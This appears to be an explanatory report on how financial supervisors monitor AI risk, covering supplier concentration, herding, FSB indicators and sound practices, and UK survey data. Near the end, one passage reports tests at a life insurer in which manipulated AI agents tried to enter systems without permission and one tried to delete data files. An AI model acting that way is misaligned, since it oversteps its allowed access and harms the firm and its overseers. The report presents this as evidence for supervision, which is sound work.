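# How financial supervisors monitor AI risk, and which of their tools could be used on frontier AI developers

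## What financial supervisors do and why AI concerns them

Financial supervisors are public authorities that check whether banks, insurers, investment funds and markets operate safely and within the rules. They have recently begun to monitor artificial intelligence (AI) because the firms they oversee use it to write code, answer customers, catch fraud and price insurance, and some lenders use it to help decide who gets a loan. A bad AI product bought by one bank is mostly that bank's problem, so supervisors worry more about hundreds of banks buying the same one. Some of the tools that governments developed for banks might also work on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

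### Who supervises finance

Bank supervisors check that individual banks are sound. In the United States, the Federal Reserve shares this work at the federal level with two other agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and state agencies also supervise some banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision*, examiners study a bank's operations, main risks and resources, and require corrective action where the bank falls short. Securities regulators oversee trading, brokers and investment funds. Their global body, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), published a toolkit for supervising AI in May 2026, as noted by GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial-market firms.

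Many central banks are also responsible for keeping the financial system as a whole stable. At the Bank of England, much of this responsibility belongs to the Financial Policy Committee. Its members include the Bank's governors, outside members, and the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates markets and business conduct in the UK.

Because money crosses borders easily, national authorities also need a place to share information. The G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that could spread between countries (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). The FSB coordinates national authorities and the bodies that write international standards, but it cannot bind any of them, and it says it relies on moral suasion and peer pressure. Its recommendations about AI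 therefore have legal force in a country only once the authorities there act on them. Much the same is true of bank supervision, where the closest thing to a global standard is the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). The vast majority of countries have endorsed its 29 principles, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use them to assess how well a country supervises its banks.

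Supervision differs from rule-making, although the same authority often does both. A rule might set the minimum capital a bank must hold. Supervisors check that the bank complies, but they can also object to a practice they consider unsafe even if it breaks no rule, because, as the Federal Reserve puts it, no set of rules can anticipate every possible risk. This matters for AI because the technology changes faster than legislation, and an examiner can question how a bank uses a new model before anyone has written a rule about it.

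### One firm and the whole system

Specialists call the supervision of single firms microprudential and the supervision of the whole financial system macroprudential. Macroprudential supervision exists because firms that each act sensibly can cause damage together. Suppose the price of a bond falls and every fund that holds it sells some to limit its losses. Each sale is prudent for the fund making it, but the combined sales push the price down further, and funds that had borrowed to buy the bond must then sell more. Systemic risk is the risk of this kind of disruption to the financial system, rather than to a single firm.

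In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Financial Policy Committee argued that firms may lack both the information and the incentive to consider how their decisions affect the financial system. It cited the 2008 crisis, which grew partly out of a collective mispricing of debt. AI raises the same problem. An examiner who inspects one lender's credit model may find it accurate, well documented and properly tested, and still not learn that forty other lenders use it. The Basel Committee therefore wants bank supervisors to look for common behaviour across banks as well as weaknesses within each.

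### The basic tools

Supervisors in most countries draw on a similar set of tools:

- Regular reporting obliges firms to send in figures on their finances and risks at fixed intervals and in a common format.
- Surveys put the same questions to many firms at once, and they are the commonest way for authorities to collect data on AI.
- On-site examination sends officials into a firm to read its records, question its managers and check that its reports are true.
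- Incident reports tell the supervisor promptly about a cyber-attack, an outage or another serious failure.
- Stress tests work out whether a firm would survive a specified severe scenario, such as a deep recession.
- Supplier designation formally names an outside company as important enough to finance for the authorities to oversee it directly.
- Resolution plans set out in advance how to wind up or restructure a failing firm without disrupting others.
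- Public disclosure makes firms publish facts about themselves, so that investors and researchers can judge them too.

The intensity of supervision varies with the size of the firm and the risk it poses. In the United States, every bank undergoes a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*.

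These tools are effective because banks know their supervisor has power over them when they answer its questions. Under the Basel Committee's principles, a supervisor should be able to restrict a bank's activities, withhold approval for new ones, replace its managers, bar individuals from banking and, at the extreme, revoke the licence the bank needs to operate. Even so, the Committee says that supervision cannot guarantee that banks will not fail, and should not try to.

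### Dependence, concentration and herding

In 2024, the FSB sorted the dangers of AI for finance into four main groups: reliance on outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyber-attacks, and weak control over models and data. Its follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), is the source of most of the terms supervisors now use to discuss reliance on suppliers.

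Third-party dependence is a firm's reliance on services from an outside company. For example, a bank's customer-service assistant might run on a language model rented from an AI company. The bank did not train the model, probably cannot inspect it, and has to find staff to answer the phones if it stops working. The AI company has its own suppliers, such as the cloud company whose computers host the model. The bank also depends on these suppliers, called nth parties, although it has no contract with them and may not know who they are. The FSB gives the example of chips, which some financial institutions buy directly but many more depend on through cloud services.

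None of this is alarming in itself, since banks have always bought things from other companies, and a large technology supplier may well run its systems more securely than a small bank could. Two further properties determine how much a dependence matters. Criticality is how badly a firm's essential operations would suffer if the service failed. Staff can manage without a model that tidies up their emails, but if a model that clears payments for release goes down, the payments may not leave. The FSB stresses that criticality differs from firm to firm and shifts over time, so an assessment from last year may already be wrong. Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply a firm can replace one service with another. It is easy to overestimate for AI, because a bank that has built its tests, controls and software around one model will need time to move to another, even if a rival model is on sale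 at a lower price.

Concentration is the degree to which many firms rely on the same few suppliers. The standard example, which did not involve AI, is from July 2024, when a flawed software update from the cyber-security company CrowdStrike made computers fail around the world and took down some banking and payment services for a time. The Bank of England warns that if customer-facing services come to depend heavily on a few rented AI models, a widespread outage could similarly leave many firms unable to make urgent payments. The FSB treats a dependence as systemic when a supplier's failure could seriously impair many institutions at once, which it judges by assessing criticality, concentration and substitutability together.

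Model herding means that many firms make the same decisions, or the same errors, because their models or data are alike. The Bank of England gives the example of a hidden error in an open-source component that many lenders have built into their credit models. The lenders all misjudge the same risks in the same direction and misprice their loans. In trading, similar models could lead funds to hold similar positions and sell them at the same moment, as in the falling-bond example but with software making the choices. Even without a shared supplier, similar training data or a general drift towards similar designs might be enough to cause herding.

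Herding is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for outages. In 2025 the FSB found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations were affecting markets, and there were no direct measures of how AI models interact. The Bank of England notes that AI could also make markets move together less, if investment managers use it to offer each client a more individual portfolio.

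A shared supplier can cause both an outage and herding, and herding is harder for a bank to notice. Suppose twenty banks use one company's model to assess loan applications. If the model goes offline, they all stop approving loans that afternoon and know there is a problem. But if the model underrates the risk of lending to restaurants, they all lend too much to restaurants, and none of them notices anything odd because its competitors are quoting similar rates. The banks later take losses at the same time. According to the Bank of England, several important lenders may then cut back credit to the whole economy, or people may lose confidence in them.

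Protecting banks against outages does not necessarily reduce herding, and vice versa. A contract with a second supplier protects a bank against an outage at the first, but the second model may have learned from much the same data and may share the first model's errors. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's internal parameters so that anyone can run it, show the difference most clearly. A bank can run such a model on its own computers, so an outage at the developer would not affect it, but the herding problem remains if most other banks have downloaded the same model.

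### The five layers of the AI supply chain

To find out where concentration lies, supervisors need to know who supplies what. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, divides the industry into five layers. This is the usual scheme, and the FSB has adopted it. The table gives the paper's description of each layer, with market figures from 2025 or shortly before.

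| Layer | What it provides | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialised processors for training and running models | Nvidia has over 90% of the market |
| Cloud | Rented computing power and storage | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have nearly three-quarters of the market |
| Data | Text, images, audio and video for training | Less concentrated, but shifting towards large firms with their own user data |
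| Foundation models | Large pre-trained models that others adapt or build on | Over 300 models, though a handful of firms dominate |
| Applications | Products for end users, such as chatbots and coding assistants | Many products; ChatGPT alone had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024 |

Banks usually buy applications or access to foundation models, which are at the top of the AI supply chain, but suppliers are most concentrated at the bottom. Even if two banks choose different AI vendors, they may still depend on the same cloud company, and very probably on the same chipmaker.

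Large technology companies also tend to work in several layers at once. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, read the annual filings of the largest listed US technology companies and found that each worked in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and in three or four by the early 2020s. A bank that buys its cloud service and its model from one such company gets convenience and perhaps a better price, but it will find it harder to leave. The paper places OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier of model development but with little presence as sellers of chips or cloud services, although both are building capacity through partnerships and investment deals. A bank that uses either one therefore also depends on that company's infrastructure suppliers.

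In *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) identified 1,246 companies that produce AI in 32 economies, with China and the United States as the largest markets. Supervisors in other countries will often oversee banks whose most important AI suppliers are abroad and subject to foreign law.

### Power over banks, less over AI companies

The central difficulty is that most companies in the lower layers do not hold banking licences. To learn how a bank's rented model behaves, a supervisor normally asks the bank. The bank asks the vendor, which may regard the answer as a trade secret and may depend on a cloud company that the bank has never dealt with. The FSB reports that authorities struggle to monitor AI suppliers outside the scope of financial supervision, and that they generally do not survey those suppliers. When authorities ask how critical a service is, they tend to rely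 on the banks' own ratings. The Basel Committee, however, holds that supervisors need to be able to review what third parties do to support a bank's critical operations.

The United States and the UK have partial exceptions. In the United States, companies that perform certain services for banks under contract are themselves subject to bank supervision, according to the Congressional Research Service. The UK created a regime in 2023 for designating critical third parties, and the Bank of England has said that some suppliers of data and AI models could one day fall under it. But these powers cover only what a company does for the financial sector, and do not make the supervisor responsible for how a developer trains a model or when it releases one.

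International guidance has the same boundary. In June, the FSB (2026) consulted on sound practices for AI, which it addressed to financial institutions. It did not develop them to deal with the recent risks from frontier models, though it thought some of them would help (Mondaq, 2026). It released the finished guidance, which contains 12 practices, in October (Lai, 2026).

By then, the risks from frontier models had become a higher priority for financial authorities. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reported at the end of August that US and Canadian authorities had also flagged AI as a threat to financial stability. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that month, the FSB (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and asked authorities to support the safe release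 of models. Martin reported that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, also called on technology providers, as well as financial institutions, to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once. A supervisor would follow up with a bank that ignored such a call, but most AI developers have no financial supervisor.

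## The Financial Stability Board's indicators for AI risk

The FSB cannot require national authorities to monitor AI, but it can suggest what they should measure. Its first report on AI, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (November 2017), warned that authorities would struggle to monitor herding because some models are opaque and unpredictable. In October 2025, the FSB repeated the warning but added little new data.

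The FSB published a second assessment in November 2024. Besides the four main groups of dangers, it covered fraud and disinformation, which generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound) makes easier. It also covered "misaligned" systems, which operate outside legal, regulatory or ethical limits. The FSB asked authorities to improve their monitoring, check whether existing rules were adequate and build up their own skills. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked how authorities could do the monitoring in practice, and the FSB responded with its October 2025 report.

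### What authorities were collecting

Before proposing anything, the FSB asked its members how they already monitored AI. Early in 2025 it received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. An FSB press release (2025) says its membership covers 24 countries and jurisdictions, so most of them took part.

A large majority of respondents collected some data on AI use, but fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. That is infrequent for a technology that changes this quickly. In the eleven months between its 2024 and 2025 reports, the FSB noted the arrival of cheap, capable open-weight models and of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps. An authority that surveys firms every two years could have missed both. Most of the reporting was also voluntary, and the firms that choose to answer may differ from those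 that do not.

Authorities knew more about how much firms used AI than about the risks it posed. Many asked firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical or material the applications were. Few collected information on market correlations, the FSB's term for markets moving together, which herding can cause. Many received reports of cyber incidents, but through general schemes that make it hard to identify those involving AI.

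Even simple counts are difficult to compare, because authorities define AI differently. Some use the definition from the European Union's AI Act or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, others have written their own, and a few have none. Firms also classify their models inconsistently. Some banks that buy a model and then modify it report it as third-party, while others report it as developed internally.

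This can badly distort the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the banks in each of two countries run 100 AI applications: 30 bought and used unchanged, 40 bought and modified, and 30 built in-house. If the banks in the first country classify the modified applications as third-party, they report that 70% of their AI comes from outside. If the banks in the second country classify them as internal, they report 30% for the same software.

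### Direct and proxy indicators

The FSB responded with a list of direct and proxy indicators. A direct indicator measures what the supervisor cares about. One direct indicator of AI adoption is an inventory of AI applications, sorted by the financial activity they support, the type of AI and how much they matter to the business. A proxy indicator is a substitute for when direct data are missing or too expensive to collect. Proxies for adoption include the number of AI patents banks file, the number of AI specialists they try to hire, and how often they discuss AI in reports to investors.

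Proxies are cheap, and some are very up to date. The US Census Bureau, for example, publishes figures every two weeks on whether businesses use AI to produce goods and services. However, its survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly, and they are the most likely to cause systemic trouble.

Proxies can also show different trends. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years. AI's share of their applications grew for much of that time but levelled off in the last three years. Yet in 2025 the Census Bureau recorded a sharp rise in AI use among lenders. One likely explanation is that a bank that rents a language model has invented nothing to patent. If so, patents are a poor guide to the kind of AI use that creates third-party dependence. The FSB recommends that authorities look at several proxies together.

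For cyber risk, fraud and weak control over models, most of the FSB's indicators are counts or shares. They include the number of AI-related attacks on financial firms, leaks of confidential data to outside AI tools, and fraud cases that involve deepfakes, as well as the share of a firm's models that are AI models. The FSB also wants supervisors to add up their own findings about AI models so that they can spot problems that recur across banks.

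Some of these indicators are much easier to count than others. Examiners know when they have criticised a bank's AI model, but a bank that receives a convincing fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The FSB suggests using customer complaints as an early sign of AI fraud, but customers usually cannot tell either. The standard incident reporting format it published in April 2025 should make the counts easier to compare across countries, but victims still cannot report the use of AI if they did not recognise it.

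### Who holds the data on suppliers

The most detailed indicators concern suppliers, because authorities have more experience monitoring third-party dependence than any other AI-related risk. The FSB expects most of the data to come from financial firms and some from public sources. The table lists the main indicators for each subject and the most likely data sources.

| Subject | Main indicators | Who holds the data |
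|---|---|---|
| Third-party relationships | Share of AI applications that come from outside companies, use pre-trained models or run off the firm's premises; incidents at AI suppliers | Financial firms |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; AI services that firms name in their recovery and resolution plans | Financial firms, though supervisors have some of the plans on file |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers; suppliers' market shares in finance | No single firm; supervisors have to combine many firms' answers, and need suppliers to say who hosts them |
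| Substitutability | Price and performance of rival services; cost and time of switching; number of competitive suppliers | Public rankings and price lists; competition authorities; financial firms for their own switching costs |
| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important firms that rely on outside AI for critical operations, and the share of the sector's assets held by all firms that do | Supervisors for firms' size, financial firms for their reliance on AI |

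Relationships with suppliers are the easiest to monitor, since a firm generally knows what it has bought. The Swiss financial regulator's 2024 survey found that over 90% of respondents that used AI also used chatbots from AI companies, and that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for their AI. The UK survey, which is among the most detailed public sources, found that about a third of AI uses came from third parties.

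A register of contracts still doesn't cover all of a bank's dependence on AI. Software that the bank bought for an unrelated purpose may contain an AI model. The FSB therefore suggests measuring how many of a firm's third-party business applications rely on AI, which the firm could find out only by asking each vendor. A bank may also depend on pre-trained models and open-source software without a contract with the developers, which leaves it few ways to make anyone fix a serious bug in the software.

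Criticality is harder to assess, because authorities mostly rely on firms' own ratings. They can partly check these ratings against documents that banks prepare for other purposes, which the FSB's list also draws on. Resolution plans may name the AI services a bank uses, and the Basel Committee's principles for operational resilience call for banks to map the connections on which their critical operations depend. If a bank rates an AI service as unimportant in a survey but includes it on that map, its supervisor has good reason to question the rating.

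Measuring concentration requires information from many firms. A bank knows its own suppliers but usually not its competitors', but an authority can combine the answers of many banks. The FSB suggests that banks also pass on what they learn about their suppliers' suppliers. It admits that this is among the hardest areas to assess, because the supply chains are complex and banks have limited ability to monitor AI companies.

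There was little evidence in 2025 that authorities were examining substitutability in depth. Public rankings can help show whether banks have alternatives to their current supplier. In July 2025, six of the top 25 language models on the LMArena leaderboard, which compares models' performance, had open-source licences. But a leaderboard doesn't show how long a particular bank would take to switch, which the bank itself may not know until it tries.

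Supervisors can assess systemic importance by combining the answers on criticality with figures they already have. The FSB proposes measuring both the number of firms that depend on an AI supplier for critical operations and their share of assets, because twenty small lenders may together hold fewer assets than one global bank.

### A worked example of concentration

The FSB lists counts and market shares but does not prescribe a formula for combining them. Economists often use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. It equals 10,000 if one supplier has the whole market and is close to zero if there are a great many small ones.

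All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that four AI vendors, A, B, C and D, provide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the critical AI services that a country's banks use. The index for vendors is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Now suppose that A and D both run on one cloud, while B and C both run on another. Each cloud carries 50% of the critical services, so the index for clouds is:

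50² + 50² = 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000

The index is higher for clouds because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. Combining shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the index, which is 800 for A and D and 1,200 for B and C. As long as each vendor uses only one cloud, the index for clouds can't be lower than the index for vendors. If both cloud companies bought all their processors from the same chipmaker, the index for chips would be 10,000.

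A supervisor who counted only vendors would find four and miss any cloud they shared. A bank that uses A would make the same mistake if it chose D as its backup instead of B or C. The contract with D would protect the bank against A's bankruptcy, but an outage at the cloud A and D share would take down both vendors.

The index can also mislead, because it can rise when the banks become safer. Suppose A splits its work evenly between the two clouds and can move all of it to either one in an emergency. The first cloud now carries 30% of critical services and the second carries 70%, so the index rises to 5,800. But an outage at the first cloud would now interrupt only D's 10%, down from 50%, and an outage at the second would still interrupt 50%. A supervisor who looked only at the index would conclude that the risk had grown. This is a good reason to collect data on substitutability as well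 as concentration, as the FSB recommends.

### Why herding has no direct indicator

A direct indicator of herding could be a measure of how different firms' AI models interact, or the results of a stress test, but the FSB had neither in 2025.

The main obstacle is working out whether AI caused firms to trade alike. If forty funds sell the same bond on the same morning, they may have used similar models, read the same news or followed the same rule about credit ratings. To distinguish these causes, a supervisor would need to know which decisions the models made, and firms disclose little about that. Statistical methods can help, but a relationship that holds in calm markets may not hold in a crisis, when herding would do the most damage.

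The FSB therefore offers only proxies. One is the number of institutions that use each popular pre-trained model, together with the model's main features and the data behind it. This is close to a measure of supplier concentration, and some authorities assess the two risks together. But the count could easily mislead them, because twenty banks can use the same language model to summarise meetings without making their lending any more alike. It would be far more useful if it covered only models that firms use for the same kind of decision.

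A second proxy is the statistical association between AI adoption and price swings in a particular market. The FSB thinks authorities will need academics' help with this, and cites as an early example Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading. The FSB also proposes tracking how far AI systems trade, grant credit or allocate investments without human involvement, because there may be nobody to interrupt a chain of similar decisions. This proxy is more about how much harm herding could do than whether it is happening.

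### Misaligned AI systems

The FSB considers an AI system misaligned if its objectives, outputs or decision-making diverge from the standards its developers or users intended. This is broader than the usual meaning in AI safety research, where a misaligned system pursues goals its designers did not intend. The FSB lists false statements by language models, models that nobody can explain, and a lack of information about training data among the causes. A chatbot that quotes a customer the wrong interest rate could therefore qualify as misaligned, as could a trading agent that learned to manipulate prices.

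The FSB concluded that specific indicators were hard to identify because methods for finding and correcting misaligned systems were undeveloped. As a stopgap, it suggested that authorities review firms' model inventories and risk management, particularly the share of critical AI systems that firms have not calibrated to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits.

This is probably the weakest indicator in the report. To report the figure, a bank would have to know which of its critical systems were misaligned, and it would presumably fix those systems or switch them off before reporting. A reported share of zero could mean that the systems were well behaved or that the bank had not checked them carefully. The problem is worse if the bank rents the model, because the developer decides how to train it and may change it later.

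### The 12 sound practices

In June 2026, the FSB moved from what authorities should measure to what financial firms should do. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) presented a "menu" of 12 practices for consultation:

- Practices 1 to 4 cover the whole organisation. The board sets the direction for AI, managers have clear responsibilities, the firm documents and manages AI risks, and it keeps its skills and rules up to date.
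- Practices 5 to 10 cover each use of AI. The firm assesses how material and risky the use is, selects a suitable model, looks after the data, considers whether it can explain the results, tests performance, and arranges human oversight.
- Practices 11 and 12 deal with cyber security and outside suppliers.

The FSB expects more of large, complex and highly connected firms, and of any firm that uses AI in critical functions. A small insurer with a low-risk application might apply only a few of the practices.

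Several of the FSB's sound practices would produce the records on which the 2025 indicators depend. Supervisors can collect inventories of AI applications and add up materiality ratings only if banks prepare them. The law firm Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) suggests that financial institutions maintain a central inventory of their AI systems, strengthen their management of outside suppliers, and compare their existing controls with the FSB's list.

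The practices are voluntary, and the FSB said it did not intend them as an international standard. But it strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them, and Skadden thought they were likely to influence what supervisors do. A bank may therefore find it hard to treat a practice as optional if its examiner asks about it.

The FSB's (2026) published list of respondents includes the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the AI Standards Lab. The trade association GFMA supported much of the draft. It broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the benefits and risks, and welcomed the recognition that not adopting AI also carries risks. A bank without AI might be worse at catching fraud, for example. GFMA's main concern was that the practices and case studies might later become prescriptive. It wanted the final version to remain based on principles, proportionate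 and neutral about technology.

Case studies may not apply well to other institutions, because each describes what one institution did with one system. A control that made sense for a global bank's trading model could be a waste of effort at a small lender. This is much less of a problem for common definitions, since two banks can test their models in completely different ways and still mean the same thing by "third-party model". Without shared definitions, differences between banks' answers to a supervisor may reflect little more than differences in how they use the terms.

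Technology neutrality is harder to reconcile with monitoring. It means applying the same rules whether a bank makes a decision with AI, a spreadsheet or a committee. This is sensible for rules, since a bad loan is equally bad however the bank decided to make it. The authorities the FSB interviewed in 2025 preferred to keep the principle, but some acknowledged that it is in tension with assessing AI-specific risks. Supervisors cannot learn how much AI firms use from reporting forms that never mention it.

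Common definitions also have drawbacks. AI changes quickly, and a definition written for credit-scoring models may not suit AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Each revision makes new figures harder to compare with old ones. Firms also have to pay staff to fill in the forms. Respondents to the 2025 survey nevertheless wanted international bodies to develop comparable categories and indicators, and the FSB promised to help align them. Respondents also suggested cutting surveys to a few valuable questions. One authority credited simple questions for the very high response rate to its voluntary survey.

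### The final version and the priorities for 2027

The law firm Orrick (2026) noted in June that the FSB had scheduled the final report for October, and the FSB published it on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The final report still had 12 practices, all voluntary, so GFMA got most of what it had asked for. The additions on documentation may matter most for monitoring, if they lead firms to keep better records.

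The final report also includes a case study relevant to misalignment. During tests at a large life insurer, people manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files, DIGIT reported. Manipulation by an outsider is partly a security problem, but the tests suggest a better indicator than the one the FSB proposed in 2025. Supervisors could ask how often an agent oversteps its limits in a standard set of tests. A bank could answer that even about a model it rented, without having to declare its own systems misaligned.

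The FSB's members met in Basel in November and made AI one of their priorities for 2027, according to *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. They were worried that borrowing to pay for AI investment was growing rapidly and could end in defaults if AI companies' valuations or revenues fell short of expectations. The 2025 indicators would give little warning of this, because they treat banks as customers of AI companies and don't measure how much banks have lent to those companies.

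## The UK survey of AI in financial firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have made the most developed public attempt to measure how far financial firms depend on outside AI, through a survey they ran in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The latest results appeared in October in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The two authorities ask firms how much their AI systems matter, who built them, and which companies supply the cloud services, models and data. Few of the authorities that the FSB questioned in 2025 asked the first of these questions.

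### Who answers and what they count

The survey is voluntary, and the way the Bank of England and the FCA recruit firms has changed. In 2019 they contacted almost 300 firms and received 106 responses, according to the Bank of England's first *Machine learning in UK financial services* report. In 2022 they contacted 168 and received 71. That year the Bank heard back from 70% of the firms it approached, and the FCA from only 21%. The Bank tried to cover a significant share of each type of firm it oversees, and added a few small firms that it considered advanced in machine learning. No small fintech company or start-up replied to either authority. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) warned that the sample leaned towards larger firms and did not represent the whole industry.

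The 2024 survey drew 118 responses, 50 of them from UK banks. The 2026 survey was open from 5 June to 31 July and covered generative AI and AI agents, according to the Bank of England's *PRA Regulatory Digest* (2026). In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), the law firm Burges Salmon encouraged all firms to complete it. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms responded, but only 105 completed the full version, which had the detailed questions about agents.

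Most of the headline percentages are shares of AI systems, which the authorities called "applications" in 2022 and "use cases" in 2024. In 2022 they asked firms to count applications separately if these had different business purposes or significantly different components. A bank that used one language model both to summarise phone calls and to check contracts would therefore have reported two applications.

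In both 2022 and 2024, the authorities counted a system as third-party if an outside company did most of the work of developing or deploying it. This definition misses much of firms' dependence on outside companies. If a bank's own programmers build a customer-service assistant around a rented language model, they may well have done most of the work, so the bank can report the assistant as internal even though it will stop working if the model does. The Bank of England acknowledged in 2022 that the line between internal and external systems was becoming blurred.

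To measure concentration, the authorities asked each firm in 2024 to name its top three suppliers of cloud services, of models and of data. They then calculated the share of all mentions that went to the three most-named suppliers in each category. For models, it was 44%. This method can understate how heavily firms depend on one supplier. If ten banks all relied mainly on the same model company, and each also named two minor suppliers that no other bank used, the shared company would get 10 of the 30 mentions and the top three together would get 12, or 40%.

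### Adoption, suppliers and agents in 2026

In 2026, 86% of respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The authorities cautioned against direct comparisons because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. The headline figure in the 2022 report was 72%, but it included firms still developing their first applications, so comparing it with the 75% for 2024 would understate the growth in adoption.

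Third-party systems made up 39% of all AI systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. In 2019, 76% of applications were internal, which implies that the third-party share was about 24% and fell between 2019 and 2022. Much of that fall could be due to different firms answering the survey.

The three largest suppliers of cloud and computing accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. The nearest figure for 2024 was 73%, for cloud alone. The Treasury has since designated four cloud companies for direct oversight. Concentration was lower among model suppliers, but the top three's share of mentions rose from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). For data suppliers, the share rose from 25% to 33%. In 2022 firms named 36 model suppliers, and only 7% of firms used the most popular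 one. A few general-purpose language models have probably since taken over work that firms used to give to many specialised vendors.

AI agents were common by the summer of 2026. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed them and another 14% planned to within a year. Most used agents to support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that could carry out actions within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any sensitive task such as executing trades or initiating payments.

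In the 2024 survey, 2% of AI systems made fully autonomous decisions. The new figure is 2% of firms, so the matching percentages don't show that nothing changed, because one firm can run a single autonomous agent or a thousand.

Firms know much less about third-party AI than about the AI they build themselves. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reported that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the vendor. More than half had difficulty applying model risk management, the routines banks use to test and approve models, to vendors' models.

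The 77% figure may be too high, because a firm that doesn't regularly check a system may know less about it than it thinks. Almost all the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

### Why the 53% figure is easy to misread

The figure that received most attention was the third-party share of high-materiality systems, which rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. A reader might conclude that important systems from outside suppliers make up a growing part of all the AI in UK finance. But over the same period, high-materiality systems fell from 16% of all systems to about 7%. Multiplying the two percentages for each year gives the third-party, high-materiality systems as a share of everything firms reported:

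2024: 16% × 35% = 5.6%

2026: 7% × 53% = 3.7%

The share fell by about a third, which is too much for rounding to explain. The 2024 figure is also close to the one implied by the report published that year. In that report, a third of all systems were third-party and firms rated 16% of those as high materiality, so 5.3% of all systems were both.

The same method gives the share of every kind of system.

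| Share of all reported AI systems | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High materiality, third-party | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| High materiality, internal | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| Lower materiality, third-party | 27.4% | 35.3% |
| Lower materiality, internal | 56.6% | 57.7% |

The third-party share of high-materiality systems rose because internal high-materiality systems fell faster than third-party ones as a share of all systems, from 10.4% to 3.3%. Lower-materiality systems from outside suppliers grew by about eight percentage points. Many of these are probably office and coding assistants. By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of all systems, and operations and IT had grown from about 22% of the total to 31%. A bank that buys many writing tools lowers its high-materiality share even if its important systems stay the same.

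The fall to 3.7% is not reassuring either, because the absolute number of high-materiality systems was higher in 2026, as Wraight noted. The third-party share of these systems rose from 35% to 53%, which would have meant 51% more third-party systems even if the total had stayed level. Because the total rose, the actual increase must have been larger. Some of it may reflect the 66% increase in respondents, from 118 to 196, so the number of these third-party systems per firm could have risen or fallen.

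Firms' materiality ratings are better evidence of growing dependence on third parties. In 2024 firms were about equally likely to rate third-party and internal systems as highly material. In 2026 they gave that rating to about 9.5% of third-party systems (3.7 out of 39) and 5.4% of internal ones (3.3 out of 61), so third-party systems were about 1.8 times as likely to receive it. Firms may be buying more of the AI they use for important work, but the ratio would also rise if their own staff had built many minor tools.

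### The limits of self-reported data

Firms rate the materiality of their AI systems themselves. In 2024 the authorities told them to consider factors such as the sums at stake, the number of customers, the system's importance to business decisions and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. All of these factors concern the firm giving the rating. Suppose forty banks use the same product to screen payments, and each rates it as medium because its staff could do the job by hand for a day. The survey would record forty medium systems, and an authority that looked only at high ratings would miss the risk of an outage slowing payments at all forty banks at once.

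Ratings also depend on what firms use them for. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members of this discussion group saying that firms often classify generative AI as high risk under frameworks for managing models. In the survey, most systems were generative and very few were rated highly material. Both ratings can be right because risk and materiality are different, but an official who saw only one of them could be misled.

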